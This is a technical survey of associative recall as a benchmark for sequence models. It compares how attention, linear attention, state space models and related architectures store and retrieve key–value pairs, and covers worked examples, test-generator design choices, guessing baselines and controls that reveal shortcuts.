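# Associative recall as a benchmark for sequence models, and how equal scores can hide different algorithms

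## The lookup task and the models it compares

Associative recall (AR) is a synthetic test for sequence models, the neural networks that take in a string of symbols and predict the next one. The model reads a list of pairs, then meets the first half of one pair again and must output the second half. Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, give this example:

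A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The correct next symbol is 3, because 3 followed C earlier in the string. The letters in the list are the keys, the digits are the values, and the final C is the query.

A model can't answer from anything it learned before reading the string, because a program draws the pairs at random. This string pairs C with 3, but the next may pair C with 7. The capital of France, by contrast, is the same in every document, so a network can store it in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Training can still teach a model how to look things up. In *Direct access attention*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) redraw the pairs on every trial, so they need no fixed test set.

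Predicting ordinary text can require a similar lookup. *Zoology* (Simran Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) gives the example of a passage in which "Hakuna Matata" occurs twice. Even if the phrase wasn't in its training data, a model can predict "Matata" after the second "Hakuna" by using the first occurrence.

Two models that both answer 3, and go on answering correctly over thousands of such strings, may still have learned different procedures. One might keep the whole string, search it for an earlier C when the query arrives, and copy the symbol that came next. Another might build a table of pairings as it reads and look up the entry for C. The two would score the same on nine symbols, but they need different amounts of memory and would fail in different ways on a long list. Aryaman Arora and colleagues examined the internals of trained models for such differences and concluded that architectures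 with similar accuracy can differ substantially inside. This report covers how far that conclusion holds and what kinds of evidence can support it.

### From associative memory to a design test

Associative recall is older than the models that researchers now use it to compare. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a memory that retrieves an item from part of its content. In Hopfield's example, the memory holds a full journal reference to a 1941 article by Kramers and Wannier, and the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the rest. The network has N on/off units, each connected to every other. Storing a pattern strengthens the connections between units that have the same state in that pattern and weakens the connections between units that differ. Because all the patterns share the same connections,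 capacity is limited, and recall errors become severe at about 0.15N patterns. Adding patterns beyond capacity makes every memory irretrievable unless the network has some way to forget.

Hopfield also explained why his units have a threshold. Earlier associative networks were linear. If a linear network has stored two associations, a cue that mixes 0.6 of the first stimulus with 0.4 of the second produces 0.6 of the first output plus 0.4 of the second, which is generally meaningless. A network of units with a threshold will, with high probability, settle on the first output. The main families of models in this reference also differ in whether their retrieval is linear or nonlinear.

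*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gave the task its modern form, in which the associations are inside the input sequence. A neural Turing machine is a network with a separate memory matrix that it can read from and write to. In training, it received a list of two to six items, each made of three random six-bit vectors, then received one of the items again and had to output the item that had followed it. It reached near-zero error within about 30,000 training episodes. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries its memory in a vector of activities, had not reached zero after a million. One version of the neural Turing machine was also nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest list in its training.

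Graves and his co-authors, who were the first to set the task in this form, then examined which algorithm the machine had learned and treated this as a separate finding from its score. They inspected its reads and writes and found that it wrote a compressed code for each item when the delimiter after that item arrived. At the query, it recomputed the code, found where it had written it, and moved one step forward to read the next item.

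Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, simplified the input to characters. Given the string c9k8j3f1??c, the network must answer 9. They compared an LSTM with a recurrent network that had an extra matrix of "fast weights", which change at every step of the sequence and hold temporary associations. With 20 recurrent units, the fast-weight network made errors on 1.81% of test strings and the LSTM on 60.81%. With 50 units, the error rates were 0% and 1.85%, and with 100 units neither network made any errors. The 100-unit result is an early example of different architectures scoring equally, since the LSTM can hold the pairs only in its vectors of activities, while the fast-weight network can also use its matrix. *Fast Weight Long Short-Term Memory* (2018) put fast weights into an LSTM and made the task harder. On longer inputs, the combined network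 remained highly accurate, while the fast-weight network and a plain LSTM variant both failed.

By then the Transformer had appeared, an architecture built on attention. Attention handles recall easily but needs a lot of computation on long inputs, so researchers began to look for more efficient replacements. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) brought back associative recall as a test for designing them. On strings of 20 symbols, where guessing gives 25%, two-layer attention models scored 100% and two existing alternatives scored 86% and 78%. Fu, Dao and colleagues took these failures as a sign that the alternatives lacked certain operations. They built a new layer to supply them and reached 99.8%. A year later Simran Arora and colleagues found that models that passed this test still did worse than attention at recall in natural text. They proposed multi-query associative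 recall (MQAR), which has several queries in one sequence and a large vocabulary.

### Tokens, layers and sequence mixers

A token is the unit that a language model processes. It can be a word, a piece of a word, or, as in the example above, a single letter or digit. The model turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

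A typical layer has two parts. The sequence mixer moves information between positions. The state mixer, usually a small feedforward network, then works on each position separately. Information from "C 3" can therefore reach the final C only through a sequence mixer, so recall experiments vary the sequence mixer and try to hold the rest of the model constant. Most sequence mixers output, at each position, a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and earlier ones. They differ in where the weights come from and in what the model must store to compute the sum.

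### Softmax attention and its growing cache

In attention, each token's vector $x_t$ gives rise to three others through learned matrices: a query vector $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key vector $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value vector $v_t = W_V x_t$. The names echo the parts of the recall task, but the vectors do not line up with those parts. Every token has all three, so the digit 3 has a key vector as well as a value vector. The output at position $t$ is

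$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t)}\, v_i .$$

The dot product $k_i^\top q_t$ measures how well an earlier token matches the current one. The exponential and the division, together called the softmax, turn these matches into positive weights that add up to 1.

The model needs the key and value vectors of every earlier token to compute the next output, so it keeps them in a cache that grows by $2d$ numbers per token in each layer. The computation for each new token grows with the length of the context, and the computation for a whole training sequence grows with the square of its length. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argue that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

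### Linear attention, worked by hand

Linear attention drops the softmax. The output becomes $\sum_i (k_i^\top q_t)\, v_i$, and the sum can be regrouped so that the query vector comes last:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t .$$

For every token, the model adds the $d \times d$ matrix $v_t k_t^\top$ to its state $S$, so the state stays the same size however long the sequence gets. With $d = 64$, the state holds 4,096 numbers, as many as the attention cache holds after 32 tokens.

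Two pairs and vectors of two numbers are enough to show what this saving costs. Let the first coordinate of a value vector stand for the digit 2 and the second for the digit 3, so that $v_2 = (1, 0)$ and $v_3 = (0, 1)$. Assume also that an earlier part of the model has already brought each key together with its value. Give the keys A and C the orthogonal vectors $k_A = (0, 1)$ and $k_C = (1, 0)$. After the pairs A 2 and C 3 the state is

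$$S = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Querying with $k_C$ gives $S k_C = (0, 1)$, the vector for 3, and querying with $k_A$ gives $S k_A = (1, 0)$, the vector for 2. The matrix stores both pairs without interference.

Now let the key vectors overlap. Keep $k_A = (0, 1)$ and change $k_C$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$, which still has length 1 but has a dot product of 0.6 with $k_A$. The state becomes

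$$S = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

and the query C gives $S k_C = (0.6, 1)$. The right value comes back at full strength, together with 0.6 of the wrong one. This is interference, and its size equals the overlap between the key vectors. It is also the mixed output that Hopfield described in linear networks.

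The model would still answer 3, because 1 is larger than 0.6. Interference can therefore build up for a while without affecting accuracy. If we add a third pair, F 2, whose key vector $k_F = (0.96, -0.28)$ also has a dot product of 0.6 with $k_C$, the query C returns $(1.2, 1)$ and the answer changes to 2.

A larger state can hold more pairs before they interfere with one another. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* that at most $d$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can all be at right angles to one another, so key vectors start to collide once the sequence is longer than $d$. Dennis and colleagues use this limit to estimate that a linear-attention model with 22 parallel heads, each with key vectors of 12 numbers, should keep 22 × 12 = 264 pairs apart before interference becomes substantial.

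The limit is gradual, however. Random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions have dot products of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so with $n$ stored pairs and unrelated values the noise is roughly $\sqrt{n/d}$ against a signal of 1. Hopfield's calculation for his own network has the same form, and gives a 0.9% chance of an error in any one bit for 10 patterns in 100 units. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) likewise found that the accuracy of trained linear-attention models declined smoothly as they added pairs.

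### Forgetting and overwriting

Several architectures change the update so that old content can leave the state. A forget gate multiplies the old state by a number $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top .$$

The fast weights that Ba and colleagues used in 2016 already worked in nearly this way. Their decay was a constant 0.95, and the network's hidden vector served as both key and value.

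The delta rule removes material more selectively. Before it writes, the model looks up what the state already returns for the new key vector, and then it stores only the correction:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The number $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write. With key vectors of length 1, $\beta_t = 1$ replaces the old value completely, and $\beta_t = 0$ leaves the state unchanged. This differs most clearly from plain addition when a key appears again with a new value. If the string continued with C 7, a later lookup of C would return 3 and 7 added together under linear attention, but only 7 under the delta rule with $\beta_t = 1$.

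The table shows each rule applied to the two overlapping pairs, A 2 followed by C 3. The query vectors in the softmax row are ten times as long as in the other rows, for a reason given after the table.

| Rule | Query A (correct: 1, 0) | Query C (correct: 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Forget gate, α = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.6) | (0.3, 1) |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
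| Softmax attention, query vectors × 10 | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.98) |

Both modifications improve recall of the recent pair but worsen recall of the older one. The forget gate halves the interference on C, but the model then answers A wrongly. The delta rule removes the interference on C, but the model answers A correctly by a margin of only 0.04. I chose the settings by hand to make the effect visible. A trained model computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ at each token and may learn key vectors that overlap much less.

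Softmax attention avoids this trade-off because the exponential magnifies differences. Making the query vectors ten times as long turns matches of 1 and 0.6 into 10 and 6, and the exponential of 10 is about 55 times the exponential of 6. In linear attention, the same change would multiply the right and wrong values equally, so their ratio would stay the same. The exponential's effect resembles that of Hopfield's thresholds, and *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding* summarises later work showing that softmax attention is a special case of a generalised Hopfield network. The capacity of networks in this family can grow exponentially with the dimension.

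### State space models

State space models (SSMs) come from a different tradition, the mathematics of physical systems that change over time, but they arrive at a similar recurrence. In the common diagonal form, each coordinate $x_t$ of the input has its own small state $h_t$ of $N$ numbers:

$$h_t = a \odot h_{t-1} + b\,x_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top h_t .$$

Here $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication. The vector $a$ controls how fast each entry of the state fades, $b$ how the input enters the state, and $c$ how the output leaves it. A layer with $D$ coordinates has a state size of $D \times N$.

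In early SSMs, $a$, $b$ and $c$ were the same at every step. The recurrence is then equivalent to a long convolution, a weighted sum of past inputs in which each weight depends only on how far back the input is. This makes training fast but works poorly for recall, because the distance from a query to its key varies from string to string. Gu and Dao made $b$, $c$ and the rate of fading depend on the current token, so the model can store some tokens and ignore others.

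With that change, the two traditions become nearly the same. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) gives the update of Mamba-2, the successor to Gu and Dao's model, as $H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + x_t b_t^\top$, with output $H_t c_t$. This is linear attention with a forget gate if we read $x_t$ as the value vector, $b_t$ as the key vector and $c_t$ as the query vector.

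### What a short convolution adds

The worked example assumed that each key arrives together with its value, but in the actual string they are separate, adjacent tokens. When linear attention reaches the token C, it stores C's key vector with C's own value vector, so a later query for C would return C instead of 3.

A short convolution fixes this by mixing each token with the few tokens just before it, typically over a window of four positions. At the token 3, the window covers "A 2 C 3", so the model can put C into the key vector at that position and keep 3 in the value vector. The next state update then stores the association between C and 3, so a later query for C can retrieve it. In Boesch and Wee's models, which have about 29,000 parameters, a convolution of width four adds about 500 parameters and does not enlarge the recurrent state.

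Fu and colleagues had done the same thing with an SSM. Their "shift" SSM moves every entry of its state down one place at each step, so the state always contains the last few inputs. An attention model with two layers can do without either device. The first layer copies the identity of C to the position of 3, and the second looks up that combined record, a solution known as induction.

### The architectures by name

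Six alternatives to softmax attention recur in the experiments:

- Mamba, from Gu and Dao, is an SSM with token-dependent parameters and a short convolution in front, and it has no separate feedforward part.
- Based, from *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), combines linear attention with softmax attention over a sliding window of recent tokens; the version that Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested alternates linear attention with short convolutions.
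- H3, from Fu and colleagues, joins a shift SSM to a slowly fading diagonal SSM by entry-by-entry multiplication.
- Hyena keeps the layout of H3 but replaces the diagonal SSM with a long convolution whose weights come from a small neural network.
- BaseConv, from Simran Arora and colleagues, multiplies a linear projection of the input by a long convolution of it, and serves as a minimal model for proofs about H3, Hyena and their relatives.
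- DeltaNet is linear attention with the delta rule, which Yang and colleagues made practical to train at scale.

Each named architecture combines several parts, so a difference in score between two of them does not by itself identify the part responsible. Boesch and Wee point out that a Mamba-2 block contains a fading state, a gate and a short convolution. Comparing it with a bare recurrence may therefore measure the effect of the convolution more than that of the recurrence.

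## How the test sequences are built, and what each choice tests

### From one query to many

To build a string for single-query AR, a program can draw a set of keys, give each one a random value, write out the pairs in sequence, and repeat one of the keys at the end. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer*, define the task for any string $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{L-1}$ in which exactly one earlier token $x_i$ equals the last token $x_{L-1}$. The model must output $x_{i+1}$. They require a single match because a key that appeared twice with different values would leave the right answer undefined.

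Simran Arora and colleagues build MQAR by applying the same rule throughout the string. At every position $i \geq 1$, the model must determine whether the same token appears at some earlier position $j$ and, if so, output $x_{j+1}$. Their example has five pairs and five queries. In the layout below, each column is one token, a dot stands for an irrelevant token, and a dash marks a position without a target.

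```
position  0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19
input     A  4  B  3  C  6  F  1  E  2  A  .  C  .  F  .  E  .  B  .
target    -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  -  4  -  6  -  1  -  2  -  3  -
```

At position 10 the model reads A for the second time. The match is at position 0, so the target is 4, the token at position 1. Where no match exists, Li and colleagues have the model output a special "no match" token, but most versions of the test ignore those positions.

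Simran Arora and colleagues switched from one query per sequence to many because gated-convolution models such as H3, Hyena and BaseConv solved single-query AR perfectly at most string lengths but lagged behind attention at recall in natural text. Eyuboglu, Simran Arora and Zhang write in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* that this mismatch left them "totally stumped" and that they spent weeks revising the synthetic task. They found a pattern once they measured how accuracy depended on string length and model width, rather than only whether a model solved the task.

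Their explanation is that a convolution filter fetches the token a fixed number of places back, such as ten, everywhere in the string. In the example, the second A comes 10 places after the first, the second B comes 16 places after its first, and C, E and F each return after 8. The model has to cover these three distances in one pass, and the distances will be different in the next string. A string with a single query involves only one distance. Attention matches tokens by their content and can do so at any distance.

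MQAR changed three things at once, however. Earlier versions of the test had one query at a fixed position and used at most about 40 different tokens. MQAR has many queries at varying positions and, in Simran Arora and colleagues' experiments, 8,192 tokens. If a model does well on the old test and badly on the new one, you can't tell from the two scores alone which change caused the drop.

### The settings of the generator

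Simran Arora and colleagues published a procedure with separate settings for these properties. It reserves half of the vocabulary for keys and the other half for values. It pairs keys with values at random, picks $D$ of the pairs and writes them at the start of the string, where they take up $2D$ positions. It then places each of these keys once more later in the string. Later studies adapt this procedure, and the details they change affect what a score means.

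**Number of pairs.** More pairs put more load on a fixed-size memory. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) states that storing $n$ values from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes at least $n \log_2 V$ bits. With 4,096 possible values, each takes 12 bits, so 64 pairs need at least 768 bits. To study this load separately from length, Simran Arora and colleagues kept the sequence at 256 tokens and raised the number of pairs from 8 to 64.

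**Sequence length.** With the same number of pairs, a longer sequence allows a wider range of distances between keys and queries and contains more irrelevant tokens. Experimenters often change the length and the number of pairs together. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) uses 4 pairs in 64 tokens, 8 in 128, 16 in 256 and 64 in 512. From 256 to 512 tokens, the length doubles but the number of pairs quadruples, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy there.

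**Vocabulary size.** A model of width 64 can keep the vectors of 40 tokens at right angles to one another, but not those of 8,192. With the larger vocabulary, the vectors overlap, so the model has to tell similar keys apart. Simran Arora and colleagues chose a vocabulary much larger than the model's width because the same is true of real language models.

**Separate or shared vocabularies.** If keys and values come from separate sets, a model can learn that token 17, for example, is always a key, and doesn't have to work out its role from the context. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* describes a version in which keys, values and irrelevant tokens all come from one set. Any token might then be a key, so the string needs a marker before each pair and another before the query. This version also tests whether a model can use the markers to assign roles.

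**Filler.** Filler tokens occupy the positions that hold neither a pair nor a query. They can be a single repeated blank token, which a recurrent model can learn to keep out of its state. *DART* (2026) instead uses random tokens, following a harder variant from the work on Mamba-2, so that models can't rely on a blank background. A recurrent model updates its state at every token, so any random filler it fails to suppress interferes with the stored pairs. The "noisy recall" task in *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) inserts distractors with a probability of 0.3, some of them between a key and its value, so the value doesn't always come right after its key.

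**Position of the queries.** Simran Arora and colleagues draw the distance to each query from a power law, because word pairs in natural text mostly recur within about 100 tokens and only occasionally much later. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) uses a version of their program in which the $j$-th available slot after the pairs has a weight proportional to $j^{-0.99}$. For 4 pairs in 512 tokens there are 252 slots, and about half of the weight falls on the first 12. Most lookups in a long string can therefore be short-range. With 128 pairs, the queries fill every slot, and the power law affects only which key goes in which slot.

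Other layouts give the model more help. Zuhri and colleagues put all the queries in a block after a separator, so the model can tell where the list ends. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) places up to ten of the keys before the list as advance notice, then compares the model's answers to queries about those keys with its answers to queries about the rest. This measures whether a recurrent model can store selectively when it has some information about which keys will be queried.

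**Which tokens count in the loss.** Most versions compute the loss, the error that training reduces, only at the positions where the model must give an answer, since nothing in the string could help it predict a random filler token. In natural text every token counts, so a language model has to learn recall alongside everything else. A string with 64 queries gives the model 64 graded answers to learn from, compared with one for a single-query string.

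Some studies also make keys and values longer. In the "fuzzy recall" task of *Tasklets*, a key can be several tokens long, and the model must recognise the whole sequence before it returns the value. Zuhri and colleagues collected these variants into one benchmark because researchers formulate and score such tasks differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

Okpekpe and Orvieto define accuracy as the average share of pairs a model recalls correctly, not the share of strings it answers without error. The two can differ a lot. If a model answers each of a string's 64 queries correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets only about 53% of strings entirely right.

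### Guessing floors and the rebinding control

A model can score above zero without learning any pairings. Boesch and Wee draw each value at random from 26 possibilities, so a model that guesses at random is right 1/26 of the time, or about 3.8%. A model can do better by guessing only among the $K$ values that appear in the string. If those values are all different, it is right $1/K$ of the time, or 12.5% for 8 pairs.

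Values can repeat, though, and with 32 pairs and 26 values they must. A guesser that picks one of the listed values at random then has two ways of being right. It may pick the correct pair, or it may pick another pair that happens to have the same value:

$$\frac{1}{K} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)\frac{1}{V}.$$

Here $V$ is the number of possible values. For $K = 32$ and $V = 26$, the result is 0.0685, which matches the floor of about 0.068 that Boesch and Wee report. The table applies the formula to several designs. Okpekpe and Orvieto's task has thousands of possible values, so the second term hardly matters.

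| Design | Pairs | Possible values | Guessing any value | Guessing a value in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boesch and Wee, light load | 8 | 26 | 3.8% | 15.9% |
| Boesch and Wee, heavy load | 32 | 26 | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Okpekpe and Orvieto, 64 tokens | 4 | thousands | under 0.1% | 25.0% |
| Okpekpe and Orvieto, 512 tokens | 64 | thousands | under 0.1% | 1.6% |

A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee that guessing will score low, because a model can guess among only the values in the string. If a string has four pairs, a model could reach 50% accuracy by remembering the queried pair a third of the time and guessing among the four values otherwise.

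Naming the most common listed value works better than picking a random one, which Boesch and Wee describe as the strongest strategy that ignores the pairings. When 32 pairs share 26 values, the most common one usually appears three or four times, so naming it is right about 12% of the time. Baselines like these depend on the experimenter thinking of the best shortcut in advance.

The rebinding control avoids that problem. Boesch and Wee reshuffle the values in the test strings so that every key has a new partner, then score a trained model against the *old* answers. Suppose the original string contained A 2 and C 3, and the new one contains A 3 and C 2. For the query C, a model that looks up the pair will answer 2, which counts as wrong, while a model that merely favours certain values will answer as before and keep its score.

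After the reshuffle, the models that had learned the task scored close to zero. A DeltaNet model fell from 1.000 to 0.024 with 16 pairs, and a Mamba-2 model fell from 0.849 to 0.042 with 32 pairs. The remaining scores are about what chance would produce, since a key's new value is sometimes the same as its old one. A one-layer attention model scored between 0.11 and 0.17, and the reshuffle did not change its score, which showed that it was not using the pairings at all. Without this control, its scores could have been mistaken for weak recall, because they were above the floor of 0.068.

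A model passes the control if its score falls after the reshuffle, which shows that its answers depend on which value follows which key. The control doesn't show how the model does the lookup. The score would fall both for a model that searches the whole string when the query arrives and for one that builds a table as it reads.

### Haystacks and colliding keys

In the standard layout, sequences with more pairs usually also have a longer delay before the query. Boesch and Wee separate the two with a haystack task. Each string is 64 to 512 tokens long and begins with only 4 pairs, followed by a long run of distractors that look like ordinary task tokens, then one query. The same models could hold 32 pairs in the earlier task, so a failure on 4 would point to distractors disturbing what the state already holds, not to a shortage of memory. Boesch and Wee gave every model two layers for this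 task because all one-layer models failed it, including those with attention.

There are 54 possible answers, so the chance level is 1/54, or about 1.9%. A model that picked one of the four listed values at random would score about 26%. Recurrent models scored at the chance level under ordinary training, so they had not even learned which part of the string contained the possible answers.

The haystack still leaves a simple way out. The distractors differ from the keys in the list, so a model could learn to ignore them by their identity. Boesch and Wee therefore built a collision-key version, in which the distractors are further pairs that reuse the original keys with new random values. A short string of this kind might be:

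A 2 C 3 C 7 A 5 C

The correct answer is 3 because the first pairing counts. A 64-token string contains 24 of these decoy pairs, and a 256-token string contains 120.

Neither linear attention nor the delta rule at full strength would keep the first value of C intact. To answer correctly, a model has to detect that C already has a value and block the later one. Boesch and Wee hypothesize that the first layer might detect that a key is already bound and the second might use this to block the new write. In many real uses of memory, the most recent value is the right one, so a low score on this task does not show that a model would fail to keep a record up to date.

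### What happens when the pairs move

The standard MQAR layout always puts the pairs at the start of the string. In *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba*, You, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a Mamba model with 130 million parameters had come to depend on this placement. They added two versions of the task, one with the pairs gathered towards the end and one with the pairs scattered through the string. They trained Mamba separately on each of the three versions and tested every trained model on all three. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

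| Training layout | Tested with pairs first | Tested with pairs last | Tested with pairs scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs first (standard) | 99.72 | 15.44 | 22.37 |
| Pairs last | 82.64 | 99.35 | 54.08 |
| Pairs scattered | 90.80 | 78.09 | 80.98 |

The model with the nearly perfect standard score lost more than three quarters of its accuracy when the pairs moved, although the lookup was the same. You et al. call this a positional shortcut. They also rewrote Mamba's computation as a table of weights, like attention weights, that show how much each earlier token contributes to an output. In the layer they plotted, the model trained on the standard layout still gave the most weight to the start of the string after the pairs had moved elsewhere.

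A further test had no correct answer. The string contained four groups of pairs, all with the same key but with different values. Models trained with the pairs first mostly returned values from the first quarter of the list, and models trained with the pairs last mostly returned values from the last quarter. Since the keys were identical, only position could have determined which value a model returned.

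You and colleagues also varied the length of the values. A model trained on one-token values scored 0.00 when each value had two tokens. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because training never required the model to produce a second token. The opposite case is stronger evidence, since a model trained on two-token keys and values scored 99.98% on that format but 66.82% on the simpler format with single-token keys and values.

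After training on scattered pairs, the same Mamba architecture scored between 78% and 91% on all three layouts. Much of the failure therefore came from the training strings, and the results do not show that Mamba is unable to learn a more general lookup. The layout experiment did not include an attention model, so it also cannot show whether the problem is specific to Mamba. Attention can depend on layout as well. Boesch and Wee tested an attention model that learned a separate vector for each absolute position in the string. It solved the haystack task when the layout was fixed, but failed in every run when the distance between the pairs and the query varied during training. A version with rotary positions, which make attention scores depend on relative distance, learned the task in 6 of 10 runs.

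A high score on standard MQAR is therefore evidence only that a model can retrieve pairs from the place where they always appeared in training. The rebinding control would not reveal whether the model depends on that placement, because reshuffling the values leaves every pair where it was. Detecting this dependence requires test strings laid out differently from the training strings.

### Associative Treecall: pairs without a fixed distance

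In all of these layouts except noisy recall, the value comes directly after its key, so a model can associate the two by position alone, for example with a short convolution. Aryaman Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall (ATR) to remove this regularity. They motivate it with a sentence about John, who had chicken, and Mary, who had pork, followed by the question of who ate the chicken. The answer depends on the structure of the sentence. Changing "had" to "decided to have" moves "John" and "chicken" further apart but keeps the relation between them the same.

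ATR generates its strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing placeholder symbols with strings of symbols, each rule with its own probability. The program starts with one placeholder and applies rules until only ordinary tokens remain. In the ATR grammar, the last symbol that a rule produces is always an ordinary token, and it becomes the parent of everything else the rule produces. If one of those other symbols is a placeholder, the child is the final token of the string that replaces it.

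A small grammar shows how this works. Let the placeholders be S, X and Y, with these rules:

- S → X b Y d
- X → a c
- Y → e f

Starting from S, the rules produce the string a c b e f d. The first rule makes d the parent of b and of the final tokens of X and Y, which are c and f. The second makes c the parent of a, and the third makes f the parent of e. The string is followed by a divider token and then a query, such as b. The model must return the query's parent, which for b is d.

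The distance from child to parent varies within this string. The parent of a is one place to its right, the parent of b is three places away, and the parent of c is four. The distance also varies between strings. If another rule allowed Y to become just f, the string would be a c b f d, and the parent of b would be only two places away. So no fixed shift can link every child to its parent. For example, a convolution of width four at d would reach b in the first string but not c.

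Aryaman Arora and colleagues used a grammar with 40 placeholders, 20 ordinary tokens, and up to five symbols on the right-hand side of each rule. A string of $n$ tokens contains $n - 1$ parent–child relations that can serve as queries. Tokens often repeat because the vocabulary is small, so a query always refers to the token's rightmost occurrence. Some parents have many children and would otherwise be the answer too often, so the program selects their children less frequently.

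Guessing is harder to rule out in this design than in AR, where every pairing is equally likely. Here the grammar stays the same throughout an experiment, and some tokens are more likely than others to be the parent of a given child. A model can store these tendencies in its weights and use them to guess without reading the string correctly. As a check, Aryaman Arora and colleagues also built a version that withholds 20% of the possible query–answer combinations from training and tests models on those.

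Another version of the task used sibling queries, in which the model had to return the rightmost token with the same parent as the query. Almost every model scored above 80%, whatever its size, probably because a rule often determines the sibling outright and the rightmost sibling can be the query token itself. The sibling version therefore could not distinguish between architectures, so the main comparisons used parent queries.

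## What theory shows about how the task can be solved

Researchers have worked out by hand several sets of weights that let a model answer every associative recall query correctly. Each set proves that a model design can do the task, but not that training will find that solution. Because several solutions exist, we can't tell from a perfect score which procedure a model uses.

### Induction in two attention layers

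The best-known construction is induction, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found in small trained Transformers with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. Their paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, coined the term "induction head" for the second-layer attention head that completes the lookup. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe this head as looking back for an earlier instance of the current token A, finding the token B that came next, and predicting B again.

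The string A 2 C 3 C shows the two steps.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | 2 | C | 3 | C |
| Token copied forward by layer 1 | none | A | 2 | C | 3 |
| Does the copy match the query C? | no | no | no | yes | no |

In the first layer, a head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token forward. Position 4 then holds its own token, 3, and a copy of C. In the second layer, the final C produces a query vector for C, while the key vectors come from the copied tokens. The only match is at position 4. Position 3 also contains a C, but its key vector represents the copied 2, so it doesn't match. The value vectors come from the tokens themselves, so position 4 supplies 3.

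*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one attention head each are enough, without feedforward parts. The first layer needs only positions, because it always attends one place back whatever the tokens are, and the second needs only the match between tokens. The same division works for longer keys. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers still suffice when the model must match the last $k$ tokens and predict from what followed them before.

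*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built Transformers, notes that induction has several variants, each with a slightly different solution. In AR, a key appears only once before its query, so the second layer has only one match to find. If keys could recur, the second layer would also need a way to select the latest occurrence.

Elhage and colleagues also mention a second algorithm, which calculates with positions and is available to models that add position information to each token's vector. On the string above, the first layer could find the earlier C and copy its position, 3, to the end of the string. The second layer would then attend to position 4 and copy the token there. Both algorithms use two attention layers and return the token 3, but the first stores its intermediate result at the value and the second stores it at the query.

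### A lookup table in one recurrent layer

A recurrent model can solve the task in one layer if a short convolution comes first. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, prove this for a simplified Mamba without gates, forgetting or nonlinear functions. This simplified model is linear attention after a convolution of width two.

Their first construction gives every token a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's own place and 0 everywhere else. At each position, the convolution supplies the current token and the one before it. The layer uses the earlier token as the key vector and the current token as the query vector. It stores both tokens, but the output step discards the stored copy of the earlier one, so the useful half of the state follows the rule

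$$S_t = S_{t-1} + x_t x_{t-1}^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t x_t .$$

On A 2 C 3 C, the layer makes four entries:

- At position 2, it stores 2 under A.
- At position 3, it stores C under 2.
- At position 4, it stores 3 under C.
- At position 5, it stores C under 3, then reads the entry for C.

If the rows and columns stand for A, C, 2 and 3 in that order, the final state is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

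Multiplying $S$ by the one-hot vector for C gives the second column, $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, which is the vector for 3. Two of the four entries are useless because they link a value to the key that follows it. They don't affect the result here because one-hot vectors never overlap.

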